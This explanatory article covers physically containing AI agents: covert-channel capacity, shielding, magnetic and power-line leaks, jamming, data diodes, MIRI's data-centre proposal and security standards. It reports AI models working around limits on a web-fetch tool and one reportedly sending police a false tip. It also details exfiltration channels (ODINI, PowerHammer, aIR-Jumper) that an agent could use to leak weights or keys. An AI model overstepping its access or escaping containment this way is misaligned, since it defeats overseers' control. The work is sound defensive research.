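A signal with bandwidth B can carry up to 2B separate values per second. Noise limits the receiver to distinguishing about √(1 + S/N) levels for each value. Each value therefore carries ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, and multiplying by 2B gives the maximum rate, B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon proved that no encoding method can reliably exceed this rate when the noise is random. A more capable agent might get closer to the limit but can't exceed it.

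Suppose the owner of a computer wants to limit a band 1 GHz wide (a billion hertz) to 1,000 bits per second. C/B is then one millionth. Rearranging the formula gives S/N = 2^(C/B) − 1, which is about 0.0000007, so the signal has to be roughly 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. That is about 62 decibels below the noise, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power.

When a signal is this weak, the rate is almost proportional to S/N, so weakening the signal by another 10 decibels reduces the rate about tenfold. A wider band doesn't help the sender much, because the receiver also picks up more noise.

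The formula gives zero only if the signal or the bandwidth is zero. This agrees with Lampson's warning that noise alone doesn't stop a covert channel. The formula can also be used to calculate how long a message would take.

### What does a slow leak let out?

Limiting outgoing data to a few thousand bits per second protects large files but not small secrets. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a proposal from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, recommends tolerating a leak at this rate. One of its examples is an AI model with 70 billion weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. At one byte each, the weights come to 560 billion bits. Sending them at 5,000 bits per second would take about three and a half years, while a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth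 of a second.

Text is much closer in size to the key than to the model. At 5,000 bits per second, a computer could send over 600 characters a second, far faster than anyone can read, or about 27,000 pages a day. So a limit that makes stealing the model impractical would still let an agent send out nearly everything it wrote.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also describes model weights as harder to smuggle out than algorithms and ideas. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the phone. A report by RAND, a US research organisation, warns that algorithmic insights are often compact enough to leak through many kinds of channel.

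Several slow leaks can also add up. If 100 groups of servers each held the same model and leaked 5,000 bits per second, they could send out the whole model in about 13 days by each sending a different part. A limit therefore needs to cover the whole building, or the limit on each group needs to be low enough that the total is acceptable.

A rate limit can't keep a key safe, but the owner can leave the key out of the sandbox or replace it before anyone could use a stolen copy.

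### Cables, metal and distance

Unplugging the network cable removes the fastest path out. An ordinary gigabit connection could send the 70-billion-parameter model in under ten minutes. Unplugging stops the current, leaving only weak signals that cross the gap through the air. The owner should unplug the cable at the laptop's end so that it can't carry them out of the room.

If an optical fibre has to stay, MIRI suggests ending it at a device that converts the light into an electrical signal and then produces new light. None of the original light leaves the enclosure, so a message hidden in an extra colour or in the light's polarisation does not get out. The ordinary data still passes through and needs a separate check.

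A metal enclosure blocks radio because radio waves create currents in the metal, which weaken the waves as they pass through. The waves lose about 9 decibels for every skin depth, a distance that depends on the metal and the frequency. At 800 MHz, one of the frequencies that BitJabber used to send data from a computer's memory, the skin depth of mild steel is about 7 micrometres. A 1-millimetre sheet is about 140 skin depths thick, so practically nothing gets through the metal itself.

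The openings are a bigger problem, because computers need air, power and usually a data connection. MIRI would run air, water and cables through metal conduits with at least two right-angle bends, which weaken a signal. An inspector can test the result by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring the signal outside.

Some existing enclosures built to an NSA specification weaken signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels. That would reduce a signal from 38 decibels above the noise, or about 6,300 times as strong, to 62 decibels below it. But AI servers need strong airflow, thick power cables and many optical fibres, which make this level of shielding hard to achieve. MIRI therefore recommends a cheaper enclosure and relies on noise to make up the difference.

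Solid metal also reflects nearly all the ultrasound that reaches it through the air, but sound travels well through solids, so the computer needs something soft between it and the enclosure. The enclosure gives no protection from a receiver inside it. A phone left in the box with the laptop could record a message, which would get out when the owner took the phone away.

Distance weakens a radio signal because the signal spreads out as it travels. In open air, doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power, a loss of 6 decibels. To reach the target of 62 decibels below the noise by distance alone, a signal as strong as the noise at 1 metre would have to travel more than a kilometre. A larger antenna or a nearby wire can make up for part of that loss. Distance is therefore a physical limit only if the owner controls the ground around the computer and knows what runs through it.

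### Why slow magnetic signals get through metal

Metal is much worse at blocking slow signals than fast ones. It blocks a changing magnetic field through the current that the field creates in it, and the slower the change, the weaker the current. A steady field creates no current, so a compass works inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure of metal or metal mesh that blocks radio.

Skin depth, which measures this effect, is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency. In copper, it is about a fifth of a millimetre at 100,000 hertz but nearly 5 millimetres at 200 hertz. MIRI cites measurements of magnetic fields behind a centimetre of copper that fit this pattern. Below 200 hertz, the field that got through hardly changed with frequency, but by 100,000 hertz nothing got through.

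In *ODINI* (2018), Guri and colleagues used slow magnetic signals to get data out of a Faraday cage. Their program varied the load on the processor's cores, which changed the magnetic field around the computer. According to MIRI, a sensor 1.5 metres away received 40 bits per second. MAGNETO, from the same group, used a smartphone's magnetic sensor and reached 5 bits per second through a Faraday bag, a pouch that blocks radio, but only from 12.5 centimetres away.

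The rate stays low because only a very narrow band of frequencies passes through metal. Suppose an enclosure lets through only the lowest 200 hertz. Even if the signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise, the formula gives at most about 2,000 bits per second. Changing the field faster wouldn't help the sender, because the metal would block the faster signal. Coils built to send data through metal reached only 100 bits per second through a millimetre of aluminium.

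At ODINI's rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 440 years to send, but the 256-bit key would take about six seconds. The processor is one possible source of magnetic signals, and *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of research on air gaps, also describes signals from hard disks and screens.

Distance is a better defence against magnetic signals than against radio. The magnetic field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the received power to 1/64. Special alloys can also divert slowly changing magnetic fields, but they are expensive. For a laptop in a metal box, keeping phones and other equipment a few metres away is probably enough unless the secret is very short and very valuable.

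### Power cables and masking noise

A power filter lets through mains current, which alternates at 50 or 60 hertz, and blocks faster signals. A filter that blocked everything just above the mains frequency would waste a lot of power. Commercial filters for protecting secret equipment typically let through frequencies up to several thousand hertz.

MIRI calculates that 10,000 hertz of bandwidth on a power cable could carry 10,000 bits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 66,600 if it is 100 times stronger. The group of eight server racks in MIRI's design has 64 power cables, which could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. At the higher rate, copying out the 70-billion-parameter model would take about a day and a half.

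Those figures are theoretical maximums. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes a program that sends data along power lines by varying how much power the processor uses, and MIRI gives its rate as 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, sending a key still takes only about a quarter of a second.

MIRI would deal with the gap by adding noise to the cables, which it estimates would reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. Together, 64 cables could still carry around 2,000 bits per second. The owner of a single laptop can avoid the problem by charging it and then unplugging it before running the task.

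Noise limits the rate because it increases N in the formula. It has to cover the frequencies the sender uses, and it has to be unpredictable to the receiver, who could otherwise subtract it and recover the signal. The owner has to produce the noise outside the sandbox, where the agent can't turn it off. A receiver with a directional antenna might avoid some of the noise by pointing the antenna towards the computer and away from the noise source. MIRI's design makes this difficult by putting the noise source inside the enclosure and aiming it at the servers.

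An owner who controls the noise can also listen through it. The owner can pause the noise at unpredictable times and listen before the sender can react, or give a sensor a copy of the noise to subtract. Researchers using the second method on ordinary radios reduced the noise by 39 decibels. A sender then has to keep its signal faint enough to escape the sensor, which also makes it harder for the intended receiver to detect.

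Radio noise can interfere with other people's equipment, and many countries restrict jamming by law. The enclosure reduces this interference by keeping most of the noise in.

### One-way links and removing power

A common type of data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The detector's end has no light source, so no software on the computer there can send data back through that fibre. An inspector needs to check that neither end contains extra parts and that no second cable runs alongside.

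The diode limits the direction of data but not its speed. If it points into the sandbox, the owner can send the agent tasks, and the agent can't send anything back that way. If it points out, the agent can send results at the full speed of the link, but nobody can use the link to send it instructions. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would act as an ordinary connection.

Many agents can't work behind a diode or an air gap, because their model runs outside the sandbox and needs a two-way link to send commands in and see the results. To use either measure, the owner has to run the model on the isolated computer, where its weights could also be stolen.

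Of these measures, only removing power reduces the rate to zero, because a computer without power can't run the agent's software. This means disconnecting a laptop's battery and every power supply in a server. The data on the drive survives, so somebody could still carry the drive away.

Turning a computer off also limits the total a slow leak can send. At 5,000 bits per second, a one-hour run can leak at most 18 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. To keep the total that low over several runs, the owner has to erase the sandbox between them so the agent can't continue from where it stopped. MIRI suggests combining rate limits with regular erasure for a similar reason.

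### How much leakage do standards accept?

The best-known official tolerances for covert channels come from *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a 1985 US Department of Defense standard known as the Orange Book. It classed rates above 100 bits per second as high, since many older computer terminals ran at about that speed, and rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

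MIRI's figure of 5,000 bits per second is 50 times the rate the Orange Book called high. The Orange Book dealt with programs that share a computer and might pass classified information to each other, while MIRI mainly wants to prevent secret training runs and the theft of models. Even at 1 bit per second, which the Orange Book called acceptable, a 256-bit key can get out in just over four minutes.

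RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The levels help a company decide which attacks to prepare for, but they don't directly specify how many bits per second it can tolerate getting out.

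Emanations matter mainly at the top of this scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emanations, access to air-gapped networks and the malicious placement of portable devices among the attacks to consider. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the level, which according to MIRI include X-raying components, analysing their materials and testing them electrically.

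The standard still leaves some physical requirements undecided. Its *Open Questions* include how to classify its most protected areas for TEMPEST and how to separate areas that share power, cooling and fire suppression. They also include whether network links between such areas can be secure enough for training a model across several sites. If not, people would have to carry data between the sites, which would bring back the risks of removable media.

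Ordinary data centres fall far short of this level of protection. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified facilities. NIST published a first draft of security guidance for AI data centres in 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A developer who rents servers for an agent should assume they are unshielded.

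### MIRI's proposal for data centres

MIRI designed its proposal to help enforce an international agreement on AI. One party owns a data centre, and the other sends inspectors to check, for instance, that nobody is running an undeclared model. The inspectors would install network taps, which read the traffic on the optical fibres. The taps are useful only if the owner can't send much data around them.

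The design has four layers. Inspectors look for hidden transmitters, enclosures and filters weaken signals, jammers add noise, and sensors monitor for signals that shouldn't be there. Guards, cameras and surprise visits protect the equipment from tampering.

Sound and electrical signals can travel through cooling water, so MIRI would break the connection by letting the water fall through open air into a tank. It would also put a sheet of tempered glass under each rack. The glass would shatter if someone tunnelled under the building and drilled into it from below, which would expose the intrusion.

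MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's price. MIRI's overall estimate is below 1%, excluding guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time. The price of power filters is uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them by hand to order.

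The proposal assumes a covert adversary, an opponent who will exploit any gap but must avoid getting caught. A country that would lose the benefits of an agreement after one violation might fit. Inspectors can further deter such an opponent by keeping the full sensitivity of their sensors secret.

Deterrence might not work on an AI agent. If an agent's only aim is to finish its current task, being detected afterwards may not matter to it, and evaluators often run the same test thousands of times. The metal and the noise would still weaken its signals. In other ways, an agent is much easier to defend against than a state, because it can't hide an antenna in a server or dig a tunnel.

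Nobody has tested the design. It came from a three-week survey of published research, and MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design. The physics behind each layer is well established, but it is still only a forecast that the layers would work together at that price in a working data centre.

### Did Anthropic unplug anything?

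Anthropic probably changed a setting rather than physically cutting the connection when it took its internal evaluations off the internet in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions by its models before that decision, including working around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

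"Turned off" could mean that the company unplugged a cable or changed a setting, but its other measures suggest a setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. For cybersecurity tests, it recommends a sandbox with no internet access and one outside connection, to the model's API. Unplugging every cable would cut the model off from the sandbox it is supposed to work in. A setting is also easier to reverse, which suits a temporary measure.

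A setting outside the sandbox can be effective, but it is easy to get wrong without noticing. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, an outside evaluator's environment had internet access because of a misconfiguration, although the models had been told it had none. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell the model not to access the internet, instead of saying it has no access, because that might be untrue. A model that believes it is offline may treat a real website as part of the test.

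An inspector can see that a cable is missing, but has to test a setting and then make sure that nobody changes it. An operator could also use both. If a group of evaluations needs no outside connection except to the model, the operator could connect its servers by cable only to the machines that run the model, and use settings to block everything else. The settings would still be needed, because the agent could reach the internet through those machines if their own restrictions failed, but there would be fewer places to check.

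### Do physical limits just move the trust to people?

Physical limits depend on people, because somebody has to inspect the hardware, guard the room and choose suppliers who haven't hidden anything in the equipment. If any of them fails, the limit may be calculated from the wrong numbers. Software alone has sent 1,000 bits per second through a power line, but a power-line modem, an ordinary household product, can send millions. With purpose-built ultrasonic equipment, researchers have sent more than 17 million bits per second through about 6 centimetres of steel.

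Random inspections can miss a small number of altered machines. If a fraction p of the racks has a hidden device and inspectors take apart n racks at random, the chance of finding at least one device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming they never overlook one. If one rack in 100 is altered, taking apart ten gives less than a 10% chance. A 95% chance requires taking apart about 300, which could destroy over $1 billion of hardware. X-rays and other less destructive checks would be cheaper, but might miss a well-hidden part.

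Security equipment can also create a new path out. *PowerHammer* describes earlier work called aIR-Jumper, in which malware used the infrared lights on security cameras to communicate with air-gapped networks from hundreds of metres away. An owner who installs a camera to watch a sandbox should therefore keep the camera off any network the agent can reach.

These are good reasons to check the hardware carefully, but a physical limit still differs from a software one. An agent can search for a flaw in a hypervisor by itself, thousands of times, and a better model will probably find more flaws. However skilled it is, it can't put a transmitter in a server or plug in a cable. It would have to persuade someone to do that, or happen to run on hardware that someone had already altered and know how to use the hidden part.

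The laptop's owner also has an easier job than MIRI's inspectors, who have to check hardware owned by someone who may be cheating. The owner can buy an ordinary laptop from a shop whose staff don't know what it is for, which makes targeted tampering unlikely. Once the owner has removed the wireless chip, disconnected every cable and shut the laptop in a metal box, the most likely failure is that somebody opens the box before the agent has finished.
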